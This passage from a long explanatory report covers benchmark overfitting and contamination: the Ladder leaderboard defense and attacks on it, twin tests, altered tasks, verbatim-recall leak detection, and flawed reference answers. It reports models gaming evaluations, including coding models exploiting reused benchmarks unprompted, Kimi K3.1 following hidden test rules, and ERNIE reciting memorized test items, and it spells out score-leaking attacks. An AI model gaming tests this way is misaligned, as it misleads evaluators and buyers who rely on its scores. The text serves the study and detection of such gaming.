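Word-overlap scores can leak stored answers in a similar way. In the shop's original free-text test, a vendor that knew the questions could answer "yes" to the kettle question and leave every other answer blank. If the average F1 was above zero, the vendor would know that the stored reply contains "yes". It would also know that the reply has four words if the average was exactly 0.0004, because matching one word out of four gives an F1 of 0.4, which the scorer divides by 1,000 to get the average.

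### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt proposed a defense called the Ladder, which limits what contestants can learn from their scores. The scorer shows a new score only when a submission beats the contestant's previous best by more than a set step, and rounds it to a multiple of that step. Otherwise it repeats the old score. If the step is one percentage point and a vendor's displayed score is 62%, the scorer still shows 62% for submissions that score 55% or 62.4%, but shows 64% for one that scores 63.6%. Nearly all the random lists in the voting attack would get the same displayed score, so the vendor wouldn't know which ones to reverse.

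The Ladder doesn't try to estimate how good every submission is. Earlier research had shown that, under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, no efficient method can do this for many more than n² submissions chosen adaptively. Blum and Hardt only ask that the displayed score stay close to the true accuracy of the contestant's best model so far. With a suitable step, the error is then at most of order

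(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

so the number of submissions matters only through its logarithm.

The proof counts the feedback histories that a contestant could see. If the step is 10 points, the displayed score can rise only about ten times, so we can describe a history by listing when each rise happened and which score it led to. Blum and Hardt show that this takes at most (1/η + 2) × log₂(4k/η) bits, where η is the step and k is the number of submissions. For 1,000 submissions and a step of 0.1, that's 183 bits. If the scorer instead returned the exact score of every submission on the shop's 1,000 questions, describing the history would take almost 10,000 bits.

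Since each submission depends only on the feedback so far, 183 bits of feedback can lead to at most 2¹⁸³ different models. The contestant's method determines all of these models before the scorer draws any test questions, so the standard bound for models fixed in advance applies to all of them at once, and it grows only with the logarithm of their number. With 10,000 questions, every one of the models would probably score within about 8 points of its true accuracy. A smaller step makes the displayed scores more precise but allows more feedback histories, and the cube root comes from balancing these two effects.

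In Blum and Hardt's simulation with 4,000 scored answers, the Ladder's error under attack was no larger than they would expect from the luckiest of the random lists. *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* reports a similar result from a 2026 simulation, in which an attacker with 8,000 submissions against 200 hidden items succeeded in all 20 runs when the scorer returned every score, and in none when it used a Ladder. The Ladder also did little harm to honest contestants. When Blum and Hardt used it to recompute the rankings of a real Kaggle contest with 1,785 submissions, only a few of the top ten changed places, and the differences weren't statistically significant.

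### Attacks on the Ladder

The easiest way around the Ladder is to open new accounts. The Ladder hides scores that don't beat the contestant's record, but a new account has no record, so its first submission always gets a score. Zheng shows that when a contestant has M accounts, the error bound can be of order (M log k / n)^(1/3). With a new account for every submission, the Ladder is no better than an ordinary leaderboard and the voting attack works fully. This is a serious problem in open networks where anyone can easily create new identities. Blum and Hardt suggest a stricter version that doesn't depend on how many accounts each contestant has, because it keeps one Ladder for each place in the ranking and all contestants share them.

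Hiding the scores and showing only an exact ranking isn't safe either. Zheng describes a vendor who submits almost identical lists of answers from two accounts. The vendor copies the better list into the lower-ranked account and changes one answer at a time until that account overtakes the other, which reveals that the change was correct. The vendor then swaps the accounts' roles and repeats the process until every answer is right.

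The guarantee also requires a very large test. Zheng uses the cube-root rule, which leaves out constants and logarithms, to estimate that limiting the error to 0.1 takes about 1,000 questions and limiting it to 0.01 takes about a million. Zheng's full formula, with 1,000 submissions and 95% confidence, gives about 15 million questions for an error of 0.01. Zheng notes that few organizers have a million labeled examples, and that those who do might get more out of them as training data. The bound may be too pessimistic, because Zheng knew of no attack that reaches it.

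Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets its own step, requiring less improvement when a new submission closely resembles the previous best. This makes it easier to use but less safe. Zheng exploits it by starting with a list of half "yes" and half "no" answers and swapping one "yes" with one "no" in each submission. If both changes are correct, the score rises by 2/n. The required improvement is only about 1.4/n, so the scorer reports a new best score and the contestant learns two answers.

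In *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) overfit a Ladder leaderboard on a small dataset by using its announcements to build a model one variable at a time. In their simulation, 1,000 variables had no real connection with the outcome, and the hidden set had about 40 cases. The attacker tried each variable, kept the last one that produced a new record, and then tried adding each of the others to it. After ten rounds, or nearly 10,000 submissions, the model's squared error was about 0.4 on the leaderboard, but its expected error on new data was about 1. The Ladder's theoretical guarantee is too loose to rule this out with so few cases. As a fix, they proposed adding random variation to the announced scores.

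The newest objection concerns tests that report several scores for each model, which is now common for language models. A model can then have the best score in coding, in math or on some weighted average of the two, so many more submissions can set a record of some kind. Allouah and Duchi (2026) proved in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that with a fixed number of criteria, the necessary number of test items still grows only with log k. But if the number of criteria is proportional to log k, the necessary number of items grows with √k, as it does when the scorer has to give an accurate score for every submission.

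Allouah and Duchi then attacked saved data from four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. Each submission was a random rule for sending each prompt to one of two existing models, except the final submission, which took a majority vote of these rules. In one version, the scorer revealed a submission's results only if no earlier submission dominated it across the tasks. In the other, the scorer revealed only new records in the overall average. They used 2,048 submissions for one benchmark and 32,768 for the others.

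Averaged over the four benchmarks, the attacker ranked first on the reused items but not on held-out ones in 95% of trials when the scorer reported results by task, and in 49% when it reported only overall records. The second rate varied from almost zero on one benchmark to 76% on another. The 90th-percentile gap between reused and held-out scores was 8.4 points with results by task and 4.1 with only overall records, so most trials had smaller gaps.

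### Evidence from real benchmarks

These attacks show what a determined contestant could do. Studies of ordinary use have found surprisingly little adaptive overfitting.

Researchers had competed on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, for almost ten years, often tuning their models directly on the test images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for both, using new images from the original sources and following the original labeling instructions as closely as they could. They then tested models from the whole period on the new sets.

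Accuracy fell on the new test images by 11 to 14 points for ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points for CIFAR-10, but the pattern across models suggests that overfitting was not the cause. If researchers had gradually fitted their models to the old test images, the later models should have lost the most. Instead, the ranking hardly changed, and each additional point of accuracy on the old images came with 1.1 additional points on the new ones for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, AlexNet, a model from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, while the best recent model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

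The most likely explanation is that the new images were harder. Recht and colleagues made three new versions of the ImageNet test from the same pool of correctly labeled candidates. Compared with the original test, models scored 2 points higher on the version with the images that people most readily matched to their category, and 12 points lower on the version the researchers considered closest to the original. The researchers can't rule out that adaptive overfitting lowered every model's score by about the same number of points, since that wouldn't change the ranking.

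Kaggle contests provide a cleaner test because Kaggle normally splits the hidden answers at random. One part is used for the public scores shown during the contest and the other for the private scores that decide the final ranking, so both parts should be equally difficult. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. They mostly agreed closely, even in a contest with more than 35,000 submissions. The top 10% of submissions may have overfit somewhat, but typically by less than one percentage point of accuracy. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), which covers 15 years of contests, also finds that the two scores usually rise and fall together, though both can vary considerably.

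The exceptions in Roelofs and colleagues' data mostly had very small test sets or splits that weren't random. One contest computed its public scores from 90 examples. The researchers suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting, ten times as many as the shop has. Some well-known tests are much smaller. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organizers of the ARC Prize, an abstract puzzle contest, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks by 2024, and acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

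A difference of less than a point can still matter when contestants are close together. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives an example from a Kaggle contest for fine-tuned language models. The author's best submission on the private data scored 86.0% there but only 84.4% on the public data. Anyone choosing by public score would have passed it over, because the author's top submissions on the public data scored 85.2% to 85.6%.

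### Why ordinary use does less damage

The most important difference may be the incentive. Kaggle contestants know that the private answers decide who wins, so they gain little by inflating their public scores, and may lose if doing so leads them to choose the wrong model. The Kaggle study is therefore informative about accidental overfitting, but much less so about a tender like the shop's, where the vendor wins the contract on the same scores it has been seeing all along.

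Honest developers also use the scores differently from an attacker. They have no reason to submit thousands of lists of random answers. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who only care whether a new model clearly beats the previous best are in effect applying the Ladder themselves, since they ignore the smaller differences an attacker would learn from. Allouah and Duchi's results weaken this explanation for tests with many criteria, but don't show how often ordinary development runs into the problem.

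Real models are also much more alike than random lists. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images on average, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. Models that make the same mistakes are lucky or unlucky together, so picking the top scorer gains little. If the vendor's 50 guessing models had agreed on 85% of the questions instead of half, the winner's expected advantage would have been about 2 points instead of 3.6.

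Mania and colleagues calculate that, even ignoring similarity between models, researchers could test about 257,000 models fixed in advance on ImageNet's 50,000 images and still be 95% sure that every score was within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. The observed similarity raises this number about fourfold, and a stronger assumption about how the models' errors overlap raises it to 100 million. Mania and colleagues also found that models chosen adaptively by an automated search were highly similar, with agreement of about 97.5% on CIFAR-10.

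Another way to limit the danger is to check how much information from the test a model could have absorbed. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites a 2021 proposal by Arora and Zhang to measure the shortest description from which an expert could reconstruct the model, if the expert knew the field but nothing that could have leaked from the test. A model with a short description can't have absorbed many hidden answers. The proof for the Ladder applies the same reasoning to the feedback instead of the finished model. The final list in the voting attack fails this check badly, because its description would have to include which of the random lists to reverse.

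Most of this evidence comes from people training image classifiers and similar models by hand. Automated search can make far more submissions and may pick up on details of the test that a person would ignore. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) studied language models that write programs and repeatedly revise them to improve their benchmark scores. It found that leading models exploited the reused benchmark even though nobody had prompted them to act as an adversary.

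## How can overfitting to a test be detected, and how common is it?

The shop can see each vendor's model but not its training data. To find out whether a high score comes from memorized replies, it can check whether the score holds up on new or changed questions, or look for signs that the model has memorized the test. A lower score on the new or changed questions suggests that the original score was too high, but doesn't explain why. The shop can learn something about the training data from signs of memorization, but it can't tell how many points the memorization added.

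### Newly written twins

A twin test is a second set of questions that matches the first in style, topics and difficulty. A model that has memorized the first set should do worse on the second.

The best-known example is GSM1k, from *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Hugh Zhang and colleagues had people write more than 1,000 new problems to match GSM8K, a set of school math problems. They checked that the two sets were similar in how often people solved them, how many steps the solutions took and how large the answers were. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, according to *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026). Models in the Phi and Mistral families tended to do worse on the new problems whatever their size, while many of the strongest models of the time showed little or no gap.

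A small gap between a model's scores on the test and on new problems is weaker evidence against overfitting when the model is strong, because strong models gain less from memorizing. A model that gets 95% of new problems right can gain at most 5 points, even if it has memorized every test item.

Small amounts of memorization are also hard to tell from luck. Suppose a vendor's model has a true accuracy of 62%, and the shop writes 1,000 new questions to compare with the old ones. Chance alone can push the two scores about 4 points apart. If the model had memorized 100 of the stored replies, its score on the old questions would rise by 3.8 points, which is too little for the shop to be confident that anything was wrong.

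The twin test also has to be as hard as the original, which is difficult to arrange. Even Recht and colleagues' careful rebuild of the ImageNet test was probably harder than the original. It's safer to compare models with each other. If two vendors' models tie on the old questions and one falls ten points behind on the new ones, harder questions probably don't explain the gap.

### Altered items

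Changing existing questions takes less work than writing new ones. The shop could ask about a kettle bought in the clearance sale, which customers must return within 14 days. A model that still answers "Yes, within 30 days" may be repeating the stored reply, or it may not have learned the rule about sales.

MaxxBench, published by Gavin Lo and Justin Lo in October 2026, does this for coding agents by altering tasks from a benchmark called DeepSWE. One alteration is to ask for lowercase filenames, and MaxxBench updates the reference solutions and tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* took its 89 altered programming tasks from MaxxBench. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lost 13.3 points on them, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro lost 15.8. Many agents in Lo and Lo's own tests also did much worse on the altered tasks.

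These drops are somewhat surprising because DeepSWE's tasks are original. VentureBeat reports that Datacurve, the maker of DeepSWE, criticizes older coding tests for taking their tasks from public code, where models may already have seen the solutions. The developers may have tuned their models to DeepSWE since its release.

The alterations may also have made the tasks harder, and *EsoLang-Bench* shows how large such an effect can be. Sharma and Chopra tested five models on 80 programming problems in Python, JavaScript and five obscure languages, including Brainfuck, which has only eight commands. The top models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript, but the best result in any of the obscure languages was 11.2%. The gap doesn't show that the models had memorized the Python solutions, because writing a program in Brainfuck is much harder and there is very little Brainfuck code to learn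 from.

Testing a model that can't have seen the original tasks would separate the two explanations. If it also loses 14 points, the altered tasks are harder. Without such a model, the similar drops for DeepSeek and Kimi fit either explanation. The sample is also small. The margin of error on each drop is 12 or 13 points if we treat the original and altered tasks as unrelated samples and repeated attempts at a task as adding no information. The real margin is probably smaller, because each altered task can be compared with its original.

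Rewording questions without changing the answer avoids new requirements, but it can change the difficulty. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) tested six models on 100 MMLU questions and on GPT-4o's paraphrases of them. Average accuracy fell by 5.1 points on the paraphrases, but GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 8.9 points, which memorization of the original wording can't explain. On a second rewrite, which described people and things indirectly instead of naming them, average accuracy fell by 7.0 points according to one table and 11.5 according to another, because the tables give different accuracies for the original questions.

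### Unusually low loss

A very low loss on the stored replies is a warning sign that a model has trained on them. This measure is sensitive enough that Schaeffer and colleagues could see the effect of a single copy of the test in the training data.

It is hard to decide what counts as very low. Thousands of shops answer such questions with "Yes, within 30 days", and a model trained on their emails may predict that reply easily. The shop therefore needs a comparison, for example with replies that the same staff wrote last week. If a model has a loss of 0.3 on the stored replies and 1.1 on last week's, while other vendors' models have about the same loss on both sets, it has probably trained on the stored ones.

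In 2024, Oren and colleagues proposed a method that uses the order of the test questions. The order in a published test file is often arbitrary, so a model that wasn't trained on the file should find it no more probable than any other order. The scorer can run the model on the whole test in its original order and in 99 random orders. If the model wasn't trained on the file, the chance that the original order gets the lowest loss is 1 in 100. The scorer doesn't have to guess how low the loss of such a model should be. But the method only detects training that taught the model something about the order.

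Both comparisons require the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. Some detectors instead sample several answers to the same question and check whether they are nearly identical, since a model that has memorized a test item puts most of its probability on one continuation. But identical answers don't prove that the model memorized the test, because it will also answer consistently when the fact is widely known, such as the capital of France.

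### Verbatim continuation

The clearest evidence is a model writing out a test item that isn't in its prompt. Some earlier studies gave a model the first half of a question and asked for the rest, but a good model can sometimes guess the ending. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) uses a test that shows the model no part of the item.

The study covers 20 benchmarks and four base models, which have completed pretraining but not fine-tuning: Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base. For every test question, the researchers did the following:

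1. They gave the model a few solved examples, usually five, followed by the question.
2. They turned off the settings that normally end an output, so the model answered and then kept writing until it reached a length limit.
3. They compared the extra text with the rest of the benchmark's test set, leaving out the question and the examples they had supplied.

A base model given a list of questions will write more questions whether or not it has seen the test, so the researchers had to distinguish recalled questions from invented ones. They counted an item as leaked only if the model wrote the complete question, all the answer options or background text, and the reference answer in one generated item. They ignored differences in capitals and spacing but accepted no paraphrases. For coding tests, the model had to reproduce the whole reference program, so a correct program with different variable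 names didn't count. For GSM8K, the final number was enough.

The table gives the percentage of items that leaked in some of the benchmarks. OpenBookQA tests basic science, and GPQA-Main tests graduate-level science.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek | Hy3 | MiMo | ERNIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1 | 6.7 | 73.8 | 96.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 85.4 |
| GSM8K | 0.8 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 80.1 |
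| GPQA-Main | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.6 |
| MBPP | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 9.2 |
| MMLU | <0.1 | <0.1 | 0.5 | 6.9 |
| MATH-500 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| WinoGrande | 12.7 | 12.6 | 13.8 | 14.4 |

After answering one HumanEval problem, ERNIE wrote out the next four in order, each with its reference program. One of them kept the original's misspelling "examble", which MiMo also reproduced. After one OpenBookQA question, 14 of the next 15 items ERNIE wrote matched the test file completely, again in order. It is very hard to see how a model could do this without having trained on the test.

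The exception is WinoGrande, whose sentences come in pairs that differ by one word and have opposite answers. A model that sees one sentence can often work out the other, and all four models "leaked" about the same share. The researchers don't count this as evidence of contamination.

The other percentages are probably too low. On MMLU, the 256-token limit left room for only a few more questions after each answer. The strict rule also misses partial recall. HumanEval+ uses the same questions as HumanEval with more tests, and its stored programs can differ. ERNIE wrote out 98.8% of its questions but only 6.1% together with the stored program, so the second figure alone greatly understates how much of the test ERNIE knew. A model trained on paraphrased questions might reproduce none of them word for word.

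Baidu's launch page, *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026), describes the released weights as the model at the end of pretraining, so the test items must have been in the pretraining data. It is unclear from the leaks whether anyone put them there on purpose, since the tests are available online and could have been collected by accident. Baidu offers the model as a starting point for fine-tuning and research, so people who build on it may end up with a contaminated model through no fault of their own.

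### Taking away credit for leaked items

To measure how much the leaks matter, the researchers ran the benchmarks as usual, then marked every leaked item wrong while still dividing by the full number of items. They call the result the Anti-Hack score. The table gives averages over the 20 benchmarks.

| Model | Original score | Anti-Hack score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3 | 79.86 | 78.55 |
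| MiMo | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. Baidu's launch comparison used the same three other models and reported that ERNIE had the best results in its size class, according to 智东西's *280B总参数、14B激活！百度开源文心5.5 Flash Base，拿下同尺寸SOTA* (2026). ERNIE still comes last under a looser matching rule, which counts an item as leaked whenever the model reproduces the question, with or without the answer.

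ERNIE's low Anti-Hack score doesn't show that it is the weakest of the four models, because the score deliberately counts every leaked item as wrong, including those the model could have solved without having seen them. With 85.4% of OpenBookQA leaked, ERNIE couldn't have scored more than 14.6%. It scored 14.2%, getting 71 of the 73 unleaked questions right. The other three models had no detected leaks and scored between 88% and 96% on the full test, so ERNIE would probably have answered most of the leaked questions correctly anyway.

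Accuracy on the unleaked items alone is more informative than the Anti-Hack score, which is too harsh because it counts every item found to be leaked as wrong. The model in the earlier example scored 77.5% after memorizing half of a test. Its Anti-Hack score is 27.5%, but its accuracy on the unleaked half is 55%, which is its true accuracy. This method works only if the scorer finds all the memorized items. If the scorer finds half of them, accuracy on the remaining items is 70%, well above the truth. The Anti-Hack score is then 52.5%, which is too lenient on the memorized items the scorer missed because it gives full credit for them.

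For GPQA-Main, the published percentages imply that ERNIE correctly answered 118 of its 155 leaked questions (76%) and 147 of the other 293 (50%). The other three models scored between 48% and 51% on the whole test. Unless the leaked questions were easier, ERNIE's lead on this benchmark came from having seen them. On GSM8K, ERNIE solved about 86% of the unleaked problems, close to the overall scores of DeepSeek and Hy3. These comparisons suggest that ERNIE is roughly as good as its rivals, which a first-place or last-place ranking doesn't show.

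### Recalling hidden test rules

A scorer runs a coding agent's program through hidden tests, so there may be no single answer for the agent to recite. But the agent can still reveal that it knows what the tests check. Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker of R40 Research reported in November 2026 that Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules found only in the hidden tests, as though they were part of its instructions, in 23.3% of its attempts at Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out on a computer. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did this. When Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict one of the rules, K3.1 kept following the old rule.

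*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the experiment with one attempt per task. K3.1 stated hidden rules while working on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for K3. When the researchers wrote the start of the model's reasoning so that it would list its instructions, the list included hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks for K3.1 and 6 of 66 for K3. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, so that training is the most likely source of the difference.

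Some of these cases may have explanations other than overfitting. One task asks for a four-part harmonization in the style of a Bach chorale, and K3.1 listed the four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check. Harmony textbooks give standard ranges for the four voices, so K3.1 might have learned them there. The counts also depend on another language model's judgment of whether each statement matched a hidden rule. It's much harder to explain why K3.1 would follow a rule that contradicts its instructions unless it had learned that rule in training.

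A model can also learn a hidden requirement without seeing the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose tests require an "edit_only" parameter, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that the parameter had been added to Django, a widely used web framework, in about version 4.1. This information is in Django's public release notes, so a programmer who had read them would have had the same advantage.

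### How common is it?

Nobody has tested a representative sample of models, and the results depend heavily on the method. Reddy and Karmakar checked 513 MMLU questions in two ways. First, they searched the web and found 13.8% of the questions with substantially overlapping wording and the correct answer. Then they hid either a wrong answer option or a word of the question and asked six models to fill it in. By this measure, the models had memorized an average of 72.5% of the questions.

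The second figure is almost certainly too high, because Reddy and Karmakar compare the models' success at filling in a hidden word with random guessing from the whole vocabulary. Language models learn to predict words from context, so they should beat that baseline even on questions they haven't seen. Hidden wrong options are better evidence because the context gives fewer clues to them. The models reproduced them exactly in 14.2% of cases on average, though some options, such as "Neither I nor II", are easy to guess from the others. The web search can undercount, since it can miss copies that the search engine doesn't return. It also shows only that a question is online, not that a model trained on it.

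OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real bug fixes in public software, provides better evidence that some contamination is widespread. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task to find out what they had memorized. Each model reproduced the original fix or details of the task description for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced parts of a task's description and fix, including the line numbers, when given only the task's identifier. GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have leaked them in its questions, so OpenAI used a second model to check for leaks and reviewed the strongest examples by hand.

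OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks each model remembered, so the audit doesn't show how much remembering them raised the models' scores. The findings were still enough for OpenAI to stop reporting the benchmark. When OpenAI ran the same procedure on SWE-bench Pro, the replacement it recommended, it found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

It seems normal for models to recall at least a few items from popular public tests. ERNIE's recall of most of a test goes beyond that, and the low leak rates of DeepSeek and Hy3 show that training on the web doesn't make such extensive recall unavoidable.

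### When the contestant is hiding something

Most of these detectors work best on contamination that nobody has tried to conceal. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* warns that finding no leaked items doesn't prove the training data were clean, even when the developer is honest. Deliberate contamination can also escape detectors, as Yang and colleagues' reworded questions did, and a contestant can run any published detector on its own model before submitting it.

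The value of a clean result therefore depends on how likely the detector is to catch a vendor that hides its cheating. Suppose 30 out of 100 vendors have trained on the shop's replies, and the shop's detector never accuses an honest one. If it catches 80% of the cheats, 6 cheats and 70 honest vendors pass, so about 8% of those that pass are cheats. If the cheats hide what they did and it catches only 20% of them, 24 cheats pass and the share rises to about 26%, little better than the 30% the shop started with. A positive result is equally convincing in both cases, because the detector never accuses an honest vendor.

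A good result on a twin test is much more reliable, provided that the shop writes the new questions after the vendors have handed over their models. The shop doesn't have to find out what a vendor trained on, and the vendor gains nothing by hiding it, because stored replies to the old questions don't answer the new ones. With 1,000 questions, a vendor could still inflate its score by a few points without being detected.

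## Why can a better answer score lower than an imitation?

New questions don't help a vendor whose model answers better than the shop's staff, because the same staff would write the new reference answers. Flawed references limit the score of any model whose answers are better than theirs. This limit, called the reference ceiling, takes a different form for accuracy, cross-entropy loss and word overlap.

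### Accuracy when some references are wrong

Suppose each of the shop's questions has a short answer, such as a number of days, so that a correct response always matches a correct stored answer. If a fraction e of the stored answers is wrong, a model that gets every question right scores 1 − e. With 100 wrong stored answers among the 1,000, it scores 90%.

An imperfect model can match a reference in two ways. Either both are right, or both are wrong and happen to give the same wrong answer. Let a be the model's true accuracy and c the chance that two wrong answers to the same question coincide. If the model's errors are independent of the errors in the references, the expected score is

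a(1 − e) + (1 − a)ec

If e = 10% and c = 0.6, a model with a true accuracy of 80% scores 73.2% and one with 90% scores 81.6%, so the 10-point gap shrinks to 8.4 points. In general, each point of true accuracy adds 1 − e(1 + c) points to the score. Wrong references therefore shrink the differences between models but preserve their order as long as e is below 1/(1 + c). Since c can't exceed 1, that threshold is at least one half.

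*LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025) reaches a similar result for tests written by a language model, which always contain some faulty questions. If a share e of the questions is faulty and two models do equally well on that share, the observed gap between the models is 1 − e times the true gap. The statistical significance of a given observed gap doesn't depend on e, but a smaller gap is harder to detect. With 10% faulty questions, the shop would need roughly 23% more questions to detect the same true difference.

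Results from coding tests mostly agree with this. *BigO(Bench)* (2025) cites HumanEval, where stricter tests cut reported scores by up to 28.9% but hardly changed the models' ranking, except for a few that had been almost tied.

In free text, two right answers may also differ in wording. If w is the chance that they have the same wording, the first term of the formula becomes a(1 − e)w. A perfect model that words half its answers differently from the staff scores 45% on exact match, while a model that is right 80% of the time and always uses the staff's wording scores at least 72%.

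### When a model shares the references' mistakes

The ranking of the models is reliable only if their errors are independent of the errors in the references. Fine-tuning on the staff's old emails can remove this independence. If the staff often forget the 14-day limit for clearance items and tell customers 30 days, a model trained on those emails will learn to do the same.

Suppose two vendors' models each correctly answer 855 of the 900 questions that have correct references. The first vendor's model is equally accurate on the other 100 questions, whose references are wrong. It gets 95 right and matches the wrong reference on 3. The second vendor trained its model on the staff's emails, and that model repeats the staff's mistake on 80 of these questions and gets 10 right.

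| | True accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First vendor | 95.0% | 85.8% |
| Second vendor | 86.5% | 93.5% |

The second vendor's model scores almost 8 points higher, although it would give wrong answers to 85 more customers out of every 1,000. It also outscores a perfect model, which would get 90%. If only 5% of the references were wrong, a model that repeated 80% of those mistakes would still gain 4 points.

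Models can also share mistakes without training on the same author's text, because some questions make a particular wrong answer likely. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Choosing at random among the wrong options would have produced 13% and 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

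*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports even higher agreement. On average, the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If the shop polled several models to create its references, those references would probably include many of the models' shared mistakes.

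A high c alone only compresses the scores further. The order can reverse when the model's errors also fall on the same questions as the references' errors. In an extreme case, a model less accurate than the references misses every question they get wrong, plus some others, while a more accurate model misses only some of the questions they get wrong. The less accurate model then scores a + ec, and the more accurate one scores (1 − e) + (1 − a)c. The table gives the scores (in percent) for e = 10% and c = 0.6.

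| True accuracy | Independent errors | Errors on the same questions |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 64.8 | 76.0 |
| 80 | 73.2 | 86.0 |
| 90 | 81.6 | 96.0 |
| 95 | 85.8 | 93.0 |
| 100 | 90.0 | 90.0 |

When the model's errors fall on the same questions as the references' errors, the score peaks when the model is 90% accurate, the same as the references, and then falls as the model gets better. A perfect model gets the same score as one that is right 84% of the time.

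Kim and colleagues saw much the same pattern when they used one model's answers as the answer key for all the others. The key overstated the accuracy of less accurate models, especially those from the same company as the model that supplied it, and understated the accuracy of more accurate ones. Independent errors don't explain this well. If errors were independent and c were 0.6, the key would raise the scores only of models that are right less than 37.5% of the time.

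### Evidence from real labeling errors

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, studied 34 image models on ImageNet. Removing the wrong labels they had found hardly changed the overall ranking. But correcting those labels nearly reversed the ranking on the mislabeled images alone. NASNet, a large model, fell from first to 29th, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first.

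One possible explanation is that larger models are better at learning the systematic mistakes of the people who labeled the training images, so they predict the same mistakes in the test labels. Another is that researchers chose the newer designs partly because they did well on the original test labels.

The way Northcutt and colleagues found the errors probably exaggerates the reversal. They used the model ResNet-50 to find suspicious labels, and corrected a label only if most human reviewers preferred the model's prediction. That favors models with predictions similar to those of ResNet-50, which itself rose from 20th place to second. The corrected images were only about 3% of the test, too few to affect the overall ranking much.

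Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, tested 114 models on seven benchmarks and looked for questions on which stronger models matched the reference answer less often than weaker ones. For each question, they fitted two curves relating a model's general ability to its chance of matching the reference. In the first, a very strong model always matches, and in the second, it never does. They counted a question as suspicious if the second curve fit better. A language model that weighed several other models' assessments judged the reference wrong for 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions.

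Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a reward model (a model that rates other models' responses), matched 78% of the detected wrong references, compared with 38% for other reward models. Land and Bikel suggest that its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or that its developers may have optimized it too closely for the benchmarks, but they can't tell which from its answers. Their method would also miss mistakes that all the strong models share with the references.

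Medicine has the same problem when researchers compare a new diagnostic test with an imperfect older one. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* (Omurtag and Fenton, 2012) gives an example in which specialists read brain recordings without knowing anything about the patient. The specialists correctly identified an estimated 64% of normal recordings if the reference readings were perfect, but 81% if the reference readings correctly identified only 90% of abnormal recordings and 98% of normal ones. The shop could make a similar correction by solving the formula above for a, but it would have to know e and c, and the errors would have to be independent.

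*Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) shows that an imperfect reference can make a test look better or worse than it is, depending on the kind of errors. Comparing two tests is often safer. In simulations in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, the difference between two tests was strongly biased only when one test shared the reference's errors and the other did not, as is the case with the shop's two vendors.

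### Why an exact imitator has the lowest loss

Cross-entropy loss measures how well a model predicts what the reference author wrote, whether or not it was right. For a given question, let p(y) be the probability that the staff write the answer y, and q(y) the probability that the model gives to it. The expected loss is −Σ p(y) ln q(y), which we can split into two parts:

expected loss = −Σ p(y) ln p(y) + Σ p(y) ln [p(y) / q(y)] = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

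The first part, H(p), is the entropy of the staff's answers, or how unpredictable they are. The model can't change it. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss from any difference between the model's probabilities and the staff's.

This divergence is never negative. Since ln x is at most x − 1, we have

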